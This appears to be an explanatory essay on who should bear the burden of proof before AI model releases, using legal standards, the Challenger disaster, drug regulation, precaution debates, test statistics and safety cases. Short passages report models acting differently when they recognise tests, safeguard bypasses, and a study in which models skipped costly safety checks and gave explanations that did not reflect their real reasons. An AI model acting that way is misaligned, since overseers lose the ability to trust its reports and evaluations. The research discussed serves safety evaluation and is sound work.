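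In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Judges require an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, before they commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. Some people loosely equate this standard with a probability of 75%. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (2012) complains in *Burden of Proof* that legal textbooks barely explain these standards. He suspects that the 50% threshold is popular mainly because no other number stands out.

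Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Tests suggest the model could help someone attack a power grid, but the testers disagree about whether the attack would work, and the committee reviewing the release puts the probability of severe harm at 30%. Whoever bears the burden of proof must show that their claim is at least 75% likely to be true. Under "release unless shown dangerous", the developer may publish, because the probability of severe harm is only 30%. Under "withhold unless shown safe", the committee withholds the model, because the probability that it is safe is only 70%.

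| Probability of severe harm | Release unless shown dangerous | Withhold unless shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Release | Release |
| 30% | Release | Withhold |
| 60% | Release | Withhold |
| 80% | Withhold | Withhold |
| No evidence either way | Release | Withhold |

The two rules lead to different decisions whenever the probability is between 25% and 75%. With a 95% standard, they would differ between 5% and 95%, and with a 50% standard, only at exactly 50%. Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters most when the standard is strict.

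Both rules leave out the size of the losses. With a benefit of 100 and a loss of 1,000, the committee should release a model only if the probability that it is unsafe is below 9.1%. It should therefore refuse even the model in the first row, which both rules would release. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is not enough if the standard of proof is too low. Here the developer should have to show that the model is about 91% likely to be safe.

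Once the standard matches the loss ratio and the committee has an estimate of the risk, the decision doesn't depend on who has the duty to persuade. "Withhold unless at least 90.9% likely to be safe" and "release unless more than 9.1% likely to be dangerous" are the same rule. The default still matters when nobody has done the tests.

### The *Challenger* launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. The rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints had never flown colder than 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had blown past some of them and left soot. Cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly, which one engineer, Roger Boisjoly, compared to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

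NASA's booster managers were unconvinced. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he had no data to do so. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause, and an O-ring had worked at 30°F in two bench tests, which did not use a real joint. One NASA official said Thiokol's advice appalled him. Thiokol's managers conferred in private for half an hour, and one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

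The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, heard testimony that the burden of proof had switched that evening. Thiokol normally had to satisfy NASA that its rockets were ready. This time, Boisjoly testified, the engineers had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund said they had tried to prove that the motor would not work and had failed. He did not notice until days later that the roles had changed. NASA wanted proof of failure, but the engineers had evidence only of a higher risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that anyone who had "proved" all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

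The commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position on the seals at NASA's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the engineers' objections never reached the officials in charge of the launch. Its one finding about the burden of proof concerned ice on the launch pad, which it ruled out as a cause of the accident. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, had told NASA it could not assure the agency that it was safe to fly. A NASA engineering director did not take this as an objection. The commission said NASA appeared to be requiring Rockwell to prove the launch unsafe.

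An AI evaluator who reports that a danger "cannot be ruled out" is in Rockwell's position. That report is reason enough to stop the release if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but not if critics have to show that it is dangerous. A committee can avoid the misunderstanding by asking each evaluator directly whether they support the release, and agreeing beforehand what a qualified answer means.

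NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that the launch rules set no temperature limit for the joints, that the shuttle had flown 24 times under those rules, and that a new limit of 53°F might ground it until April. He thought Thiokol had to justify the limit because it was the side proposing a change. This was a fair objection to a permanent limit, but earlier that day Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Even a small chance of seal failure justified a delay of a few hours when seven lives were at risk. The engineers had enough evidence to show that chance, though they could not prove that the seals would fail.

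### Drugs and chemicals

An American drug company must show the FDA that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so it has to run trials. For industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the government. The Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and manufacturers had no routine duty to assess the risks. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) reports that, as a result, Americans lacked basic toxicity data on the vast majority of chemicals in products such as toys and cookware. Manufacturers had a reason not to test, because the results might give the agency grounds to restrict a chemical they could otherwise keep selling. Congress strengthened the law in 2016.

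Putting the burden on the maker gets the tests done, but it doesn't ensure that the standard is right. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat found that the FDA's usual error rate is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for some milder diseases.

Some people want similar rules for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval rules covering frontier models, cites Senate testimony in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing that would require risk assessments before deployment. AI developers would have less need than drug companies to prove that their products work, because programmers can soon tell whether a model writes good software, while patients who recover often cannot tell whether the drug was responsible.

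### The case for putting the burden on the developer

Supporters of this approach rely on four premises, which support different parts of the burden.

One argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the information. A developer knows what went into the training data, what its internal tests found and how people misuse its earlier models, and outsiders often never learn these things. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. This imbalance is a good reason to make developers produce evidence. However, a developer can choose which evidence to produce, and lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. The committee should therefore name the tests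 it wants and require all the results, including the unfavourable ones.

The developer can also usually test most cheaply, because it already has the model, the engineers and the computing power. Sachs argues that shifting the burden makes companies research risks before anyone is hurt. Otherwise the cost may fall on those at risk, as it did on the alfalfa growers. But only a government can check a model's answers about nuclear weapons against secret information, though the developer could still have to provide access and pay for the work.

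A third premise is that the developer gains from the release. Sachs thinks people who want to sell a potentially hazardous product have a moral obligation to justify the risk. Placing the burden on the developer is also practical, because a company expecting profits has the money and motive to make its case, while the future victims of a cyberattack don't yet know they will be victims. But the developer collects only part of the benefit. If a safe release is worth 100 to society and 50 to the developer, and proving its safety costs 60, the developer will abandon a release that society should want. Public money could pay for some of the testing in such cases.

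The last premise is that the worst error is irreversible, because nobody can recall published weights. This supports withholding the weights while important tests are missing, but not setting a stricter standard once the results are in, because the loss ratio already includes the permanence of the harm. The premise is weaker for hosted models and where delay causes deaths, as with the sepsis model.

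If all four premises hold, the developer should produce the evidence, and the committee should withhold the weights until the developer does. How strong the evidence must be still depends on the loss ratio.

### The cost of stopping safe models

A court that punishes people on weak evidence deters some harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless acts by people who fear a mistaken verdict, an effect Kaplow calls "chilling". For licences and approvals, he identifies a more direct loss, the "prohibition cost", which is the benefit people lose when a regulator forbids something harmless. A regulator that accepts weaker evidence of danger will forbid more harmful acts and more harmless ones. Kaplow's rule is to keep lowering the required evidence while the gain from preventing extra harmful acts exceeds the loss from preventing extra harmless ones.

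In the example of 100 models, moving from the lenient cut-off to the strict one stopped three more dangerous models and 27 more safe ones. If each dangerous release does 1,000 units of harm and each safe one brings 100 units of benefit, the change prevents 3,000 units of harm and gives up 2,700 units of benefit, so it is just worth making. If a dangerous release did only 800 units of harm, the change would prevent 2,400 units, less than the 2,700 given up, and the committee should keep the lenient cut-off.

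The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose only five of the 100 were dangerous and the test worked equally well. On average, the stricter cut-off would stop 1.5 more dangerous models and 28.5 more safe ones, for a gain of 1,500 and a loss of 2,850. The committee should therefore be stricter with kinds of model that are more often dangerous, as well as with those that could do more damage. Kaplow makes the second point with driving tests, where an examiner should want more assurance from someone who will carry hazardous cargo than from an ordinary driver.

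Approval rules also affect what people attempt. Kaplow's examples include drug research and the years of study needed to become a doctor. Under the strict cut-off, 36 of the 90 safe models fail, so a developer planning a safe model faces a 40% chance of refusal, compared with 10% under the lenient one. Some developers would never train the model, and nobody would know what they might have made. The strict cut-off also discourages dangerous projects, since nine in ten dangerous models fail, but only if developers can predict which kind they are likely to produce.

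The cost of proving that a model is safe can prevent its release. A $5 million safety review would hardly matter to the largest companies, but a university would not pay that much to release a model worth $3 million to it, however safe the model was. A committee can reduce this problem by requiring a cheap screening test for every model and an expensive review only for those that show a dangerous ability.

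### Weak and strong precaution

Governments have argued about the burden of proof for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. The best-known weak version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted. The Declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This rejects one excuse for doing nothing but does not require any particular action. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by a group that included scientists and environmental activists, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

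Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle, calling it a truism but a useful one. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that people should not take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

Ahteensuu (2022) argues in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle in the Risk Management* that the distinction between weak and strong versions of the principle is ambiguous. The law professor Richard Stewart's classification, which Sunstein borrows, is more precise. The mildest of Stewart's four versions says only that uncertainty should not rule out regulation. Another requires a margin of safety. The other two apply to uncertain but potentially substantial harms, unless the proponent shows no appreciable risk. One requires the best available protective technology, and the other prohibits the activity. For AI,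 the version requiring the best technology could mean releasing a model with the best available safeguards. A committee could thus put the burden of proof on the developer without making prohibition the default.

Sunstein's objection that the strong form forbids every choice applies to the sepsis model, since patients could die from its mistakes or because it wasn't available. He thinks people miss this because they feel losses from a new product more strongly than the benefits they forgo without it.

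Sachs replies that his strong principle applies only to serious threats and creates only a default restriction, which the proponent can overcome by showing that the risk is acceptable. The restriction may be a warning label instead of a ban. Legislators could even let a company overcome it by proving that the benefits outweigh the costs. He adds that American regulators already run many licensing schemes this way, including the one for new drugs.

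This answers the charge of paralysis, because a regulator who applies Sachs's rule always knows to restrict the product until its maker has made the case for it. But the rule does not help patients who die in the meantime. If the maker can make that case by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks, regulators will eventually approve the same releases under Sachs's rule as under the threshold formula. The two differ in who has to do the analysis and what happens until it is finished.

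Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, want regulators to err on the side of caution with AI because the harm could be near-existential, but they also want the rules kept open to revision.

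### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies on AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that year and said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado opposed adopting new kinds of rules before people understood what risk AI poses beyond that of existing computer systems. Their concern is reasonable, since a costly rule based on a guess may do harm for years before anyone repeals it.

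Casper and colleagues, who quote all three, answer that demanding too much evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. If companies hold the information and no law makes them disclose it, a shortage of evidence is a poor guide to whether the danger is real. The available evidence is also skewed towards effects that are easy to measure and harms that have happened before. *Challenger*, for example, had flown nine times without disaster before its last flight. Companies with a stake in the results also fund much of the research.

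They also compare the calls for evidence with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation by insisting on more research. The comparison shows that people can misuse the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong about AI. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the article carefully, as with the CERN physicists, but they don't refute it.

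Casper and colleagues' best argument depends on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They expect the burden to be light, since large developers have already promised to do much of this.

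The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, red-teaming and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues object that they gave regulators no specific part in these measures. And a ban on releasing a model is a substantive rule, so the argument for process rules supports a duty to produce evidence more than it supports withholding models by default. In practice, though, a duty to produce evidence can become a ban. If a developer may not release a model until an independent assessor has reported, and every qualified assessor is busy for a year, the requirement acts as a one-year ban.

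### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement that would apply a burden of proof before development rather than before release. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates.

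Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the proposal as a ban. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, disagreed. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes him as saying that it simply requires adequate safety measures. Both descriptions can be right, because the default is prohibition, and whether it is permanent depends on whether anyone could meet the conditions.

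The first condition is hard to meet because scientists would have to agree about a system that nobody has built, and the most direct evidence would come from building it. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider faced the same difficulty. Researchers could study weaker systems and look for designs whose safety they can establish in advance, but the results might not carry over to a far more capable system. The statement also does not specify who would decide whether a consensus exists or how many dissenting scientists would prevent one.

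Public buy-in concerns consent rather than evidence, and responds to the complaint that nobody asked the people who would bear the risk. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Public buy-in cannot replace the first condition, because the public could come to trust the technology and still be wrong about its safety.

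The statement contains no exception for large benefits. If the possible loss is human extinction, the threshold formula also allows only a tiny probability of harm, so someone who accepts that premise has reason to want a standard about this strict. But superintelligence might cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, and people could die without those cures if the prohibition stayed in place only because nobody had the authority to declare the conditions met.

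## The strength of test evidence about rare harms

Developers can test the models they want to release now, though nobody can test a superintelligence yet. In the worked example, the developer has to show that its model is about 91% likely to be safe. Whether tests can show this depends mainly on how often an unsafe model would misbehave. A few hundred prompts may be enough if it would misbehave once in a hundred attempts, but the developer may need tens of thousands if it would do so only once in ten thousand.

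### How a test result changes the odds

A committee can measure the strength of a test result by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the result from an unsafe model divided by the probability of getting it from a safe one. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the model is unsafe, a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is safe, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

The ratio applies to odds rather than probabilities. A 10% probability that a model is unsafe is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and

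odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The example of 100 models starts from the same odds of 1 to 9. Under the strict cut-off, 10% of the dangerous models and 60% of the safe ones passed, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/6. A pass lowers the odds that a model is dangerous to 1 to 54, which is equivalent to the earlier figure of 1 in 55. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 90% to 40%, or 2.25, and raises the odds to 1 to 4.

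The decision threshold is also simpler when expressed as odds. The committee should release a model if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to the loss ratio. For a loss ratio of 100, a committee that starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the model is unsafe needs evidence with a likelihood ratio no higher than about 1/11, compared with 1/100 if it starts with even odds.

According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. A committee should therefore start by assuming that someone can probably get round a new model's safeguards.

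### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model does something harmful with probability p in each trial, regardless of the results of other trials. The probability of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Seeing no harm in n trials therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a harm rate above roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items, and after that many clean trials the true rate could be 1 in 174. If people sent a hosted model a million such requests a day, that rate would mean more than 5,700 harmful answers daily. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that.

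Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. One aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to reach the billion flight-hours in the American aviation limit, and the rule of three would require three times as long without a failure. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses why developers often could not demonstrate such reliability before a system went into service, whether by testing or by pointing to good engineering practice. Their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, reports that developers of the most critical software still did not usually supply such demonstrations. The software may well be that reliable, but testing alone cannot prove it in advance.

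### Kaur's trial numbers

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the harm rate, but a committee needs to know how far a clean record should change its odds that a model is unsafe. Kaur calculates this by comparing an unsafe model, with a harm rate of p, to an acceptable one with half that rate. Each clean trial has a likelihood ratio of (1 − p) / (1 − p/2), so n clean trials have a combined ratio of ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n.

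The likelihood ratio the committee needs is 1 / (loss ratio × starting odds). If T stands for that target, the number of clean trials required is

n = ln T / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small p, this is close to 2 × ln(1/T) / p, so a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials.

With even starting odds and a loss ratio of 100, T is 0.01. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so the combined ratio first falls below 0.01 after 915 trials. The same calculation gives the other trial numbers in the table. The last column shows how often an unsafe model would get through 520 trials without a failure.

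| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean trials needed, loss ratio 10 | Clean trials needed, loss ratio 100 | Chance that an unsafe model passes 520 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 94.9% |

Multiplying the loss ratio by ten only doubles the number of trials here, because the number depends on the logarithm of the loss ratio. The rarity of the harm affects the number of trials much more.

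These numbers also depend on the assumption that a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one. A model that fails once in 20,000 attempts may not be acceptable merely because another fails once in 10,000. If "safe" meant that the model never did the harmful thing, each clean trial would be stronger evidence, and the committee would need only about half as many trials (459, 4,603 and 46,050 for a loss ratio of 100). A test with 520 prompts would still be too small for the rarest harms.

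A committee that starts with a lower estimate of danger needs fewer trials. The model with a 12% chance of being unsafe had to get below 9.1%, so its odds of being unsafe have to fall from 12:88 to 1:10, a likelihood ratio of about 0.73. That takes 62 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 620 at 1 in 1,000 and 6,203 at 1 in 10,000. Testing can therefore settle a close case with fairly few trials, provided that the 12% estimate had some basis.

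Kaur also checked eight published test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 questions. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would have less than a 5% chance of answering 299 questions without a harmful response, and seven of the suites are at least that long. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same standard takes about 3,000 questions, more than any of the suites contains. The suites are worse at showing that a new model causes less harm than an old one. If the harm rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, their chance of detecting the improvement would range from 15% to 59%, and a reliable comparison would take about 3,700 questions for each model.

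The audit used assumed harm rates, so it checks the size of the suites, not their quality. Two of the eight suites are not designed to provoke harmful answers. One measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and the other, the largest, is a multiple-choice quiz. Developers still cite such suites as evidence that a model is safe to release.

At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the loss ratio of 100 requires 921,028 trials. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the practical limit and concludes that developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks for such harms and look for other evidence. That limit is an assumption. A company with enough computing power could run a million automated prompts, but it would be much harder to write a million prompts that differ in ways that matter and to grade the answers correctly.

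### Better tests and single failures

A developer can get stronger evidence from each trial by using a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team of experts spends two weeks trying to get a model to plan a cyberattack, and that the team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 10% to 90%, or 1/9. Getting the same ratio from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If three such teams worked independently and all failed, the combined ratio would be 1/729, far below the 1/100 that the strict committee wanted.

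These success rates are invented. If the team would instead succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, it would be two-thirds as likely to fail against an unsafe model as against a safe one. Five such failures would be weaker evidence of safety than one failure at the earlier rates. The committee therefore needs to know how often a developer's red team succeeds against safe models as well as dangerous ones.

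To estimate the first rate, the developer can try the same methods on a model that it knows has the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that companies often build such models but seldom report the results. The second rate is harder to estimate, because somebody must first establish that a model is safe. When an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last answer, the committee must count them as one trial.

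One failure can outweigh many passes when the harm is rare. Suppose an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, an acceptable one has half that, and the committee starts from even odds. A clean run of 520 prompts lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to just over 49%, because almost any model would pass. One harmful answer in the same run would instead raise it to about 66%.

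For common harms, by contrast, a clean run is stronger evidence than a failure. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, an unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean run cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nearly 14. Even a run with one failure is evidence for safety, because an unsafe model would usually have failed more often. A clean run and a failure are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 1 in 750.

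Sometimes the committee needs to know whether a model can do something at all. Before publishing weights, for example, it may ask whether the model can produce a workable pathogen design, since attackers will be able to try as often as they like. Thousands of prompts that yield no design barely help answer this question, but it is nearly settled if testers obtain a design and then reproduce the result. Even if their procedure would wrongly report success for 5% of incapable models, such a finding could multiply the odds that the model is capable by 20.

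### Differences between testing and real use

All these calculations assume that the test resembles what will happen after release. Kaur compared AdvBench and another well-known suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This suggests that the suites poorly represent what ordinary users ask, but not that they poorly represent attackers, whom they are supposed to imitate. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

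A clean test record puts no limit on the harm after release unless there is some reason to think that the test resembles real use. A model might refuse every dangerous request in English but grant the same requests in another language. One remedy is to imitate real use more closely before release, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does.

Test prompts are also rarely independent. People often write them in families of small variations on one template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the rest. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, they would provide only as much evidence as about 153 independent prompts. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of roughly 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 174.

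A measured rate of harm depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. In its report on its 2023 model Claude 2, Anthropic said it had tried 328 prompts, sampling five responses to each, and found harmful responses to four of the prompts. It did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

A prompt that looks safe after many attempts may still eventually produce harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some questions drew a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples, and proposes a way to estimate such small probabilities with fewer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that measures how readily each question in a small test set draws out the harmful behaviour, then forecasts the worst cases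 among a much larger number of users. Both methods could considerably reduce the amount of testing needed, but estimates for known questions don't cover attacks that nobody has thought to try.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and overseers may struggle to notice. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

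### Combining evidence in a safety case

If no single test is strong enough, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose automated tests have a likelihood ratio of 1/5 and an expert red team's results have a ratio of 1/4. The combined ratio is 1/20 only if their errors are independent. If the red team reused the developer's prompts, the combined ratio might be only slightly below 1/5.

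A safety case sets out how such evidence, taken together, is supposed to support a claim about safety. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, and other safety-critical industries later adopted it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim might be that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The developer divides this into narrower claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports the claim.

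The developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would stop it from using the ability, or that it can be trusted not to use it. A case that relies on more than one of these arguments can still hold if one of them is weak. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example case and lists the unresolved doubts about it. Many of these doubts would defeat the case if it relied only on the model's inability to cause harm, but they matter less because the case relies heavily on controls.

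Splitting a claim into parts also reveals how much doubt has built up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. It depends on three narrower claims:

- monitoring detects every such attack within one day;
- staff update the safety case within five more days;
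- the developer shuts the model down within one day after that.

They gave these claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. After they allowed for doubts about the reasoning that connected the evidence to the claims, overall confidence was only about 20%. For overall confidence to reach 95%, each of the seven uncertain components would need a probability of about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. The argument covered only a small part of a full safety case.

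The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them. In practice, one team with one budget may do the monitoring, the updating and the shutdown, so the three would tend to succeed or fail together. The chance that all of them hold would then be higher than 20%. When a developer instead offers several lines of evidence as backups for one another, shared causes make it more likely that all of them fail. Two backups that each fail 10% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if the same mistake causes both failures. A committee should therefore ask what could make several parts of the case wrong at once.

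Barrett and colleagues also found circular reasoning in how new attacks are handled. A developer cannot test for an attack nobody has imagined, so it promises to monitor for new attacks after release. But nobody can be confident that monitoring would detect an unknown attack, and estimating the remaining risk requires estimating the harm that attack would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit and recover from damage whatever its cause.

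In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly that in many AI safety cases, developers argue that a model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it at release. Aircraft makers base their safety arguments on design decisions made years earlier as well as on tests. An AI developer could similarly cite its decision to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. Such evidence avoids the sample-size problem, though the developer would still have to show that the exclusion worked.

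A safety case can also become "paper safety", a document that people write to justify a decision they have already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence throughout development. Both could be right, since a developer that starts writing its case a week before launch has a strong incentive to look for support rather than problems.

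Precise numbers can make a weak case look strong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* gives an example with a top-level target of 1 in 10,000. One of the doubts listed for the example is that nobody derived this figure or assessed how confident to be of meeting it. If the figure were a decision threshold, it would imply a loss ratio of 9,999, and a committee should ask which losses the developer had in mind.

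In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The company's guidelines cover training runs, but two provisions would also suit releases. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that another team member must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. The dissenter is most useful for catching errors shared by several parts of a safety case, because the people who wrote those parts are badly placed to see them.

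### Whether AI models look for evidence

A company that delegates deployment decisions to AI agents has to consider whether the agents will look at the evidence at all. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested this with SAFE, a set of 900 invented scenarios. Each of four models had to decide whether to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection, and could inspect safety evidence before deciding. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

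The scenarios varied the probability that inspection would reveal a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), the severity of the problem and how the evidence was made available. Inspection carried either a penalty of 0, 10, 30 or 60 points or a risk that a mandatory review would cancel the project. Each model went through every scenario five times. The last column below comes from a separate experiment with 50 selected scenarios, in which all four models always inspected when the penalty was 0 points.

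| Model | Inspected, overall | Inspected as the probability of a problem rose from 10% to 70% | Inspected when it cost 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | Near the maximum throughout | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 60% to 81% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 60% to 74% | 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 40% to 53% | 18% |

How often the models inspected depended much more on the severity of the possible problem than on its probability. OpenAI's o3 inspected in 15% of cases when the problem would be negligible and in 89% when it would be severe. The models were better at acting on evidence of problems than at looking for it. Once they had seen evidence that justified stopping a launch, they stopped it in 88% to 100% of cases.

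The models' weak response to probability is hard to defend. Finding a problem serious enough to make the launch fail saves 150 points, so the expected value of inspecting is 150 times the probability of such a problem, minus the points spent on the inspection. If an inspection takes 30 points, a model should skip it when the probability is 10%, since it would save only 15 points on average, and inspect when the probability is 70%, since it would save 105. Yet the models explained almost all their decisions in terms of expected value. When Tafveez raised the probability in selected cases where Sonnet had skipped the evidence, Sonnet mentioned the change in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. A company therefore cannot rely on an agent's explanation to learn what drove its decision.

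The models did not seem to be avoiding information that would require them to act. When they could inspect without giving up points, a duty to fix whatever they found deterred them little unless it came with a threat of delay or cancellation. When they had to give up 60 points to inspect, adding a duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus inspect more often, perhaps because it made the check look like part of the procedure.

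The scenarios were artificial, and each one told the model it could look for evidence, which a real task might not do. The severe problems also involved discrimination against a protected group, so the models may have been reacting to the kind of harm as well as its size. Still, cost had a large effect, and a company can easily remove it by running the safety check before every deployment and paying for it from a separate budget, so no agent has to decide whether the evidence is worth the price.

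## The option value of waiting

Even if a separate budget pays for a safety check, the check delays the model's benefits. The threshold formula leaves out this delay because it compares releasing a model now with never releasing it. In the worked example, a safe model brings a benefit of 100, an unsafe one causes a loss of 1,000, and the chance that the model is unsafe is 5%. Releasing it now has an expected value of 45, which is better than never releasing it, but waiting may be better than both.

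### How good a test must be

Suppose a few months of testing would show for certain whether the model is unsafe, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, from 100 to 90. The model has a 95% chance of proving safe, in which case the committee releases it and people gain 90. If it proves unsafe, the committee withholds it and nobody gains or loses. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, nearly twice as much as releasing now, so an immediate release would be premature even though its expected value is positive.

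Real tests miss things. If the test passes every safe model but catches only a share s of unsafe ones, the committee will still release some unsafe models by mistake, and waiting is worth

85.5 − 50 × (1 − s)

This is more than 45 when s is above 19%. Even a rather poor test can justify waiting, because the delay reduces the expected value by only 9.5 and a perfect test would raise it by 50. If the test also gave false alarms for 10% of safe models, it would have to catch about 36% of unsafe ones to justify the delay.

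| Share of unsafe models the test catches | Value of waiting | Highest probability of harm at which to release now |
|---|---|---|
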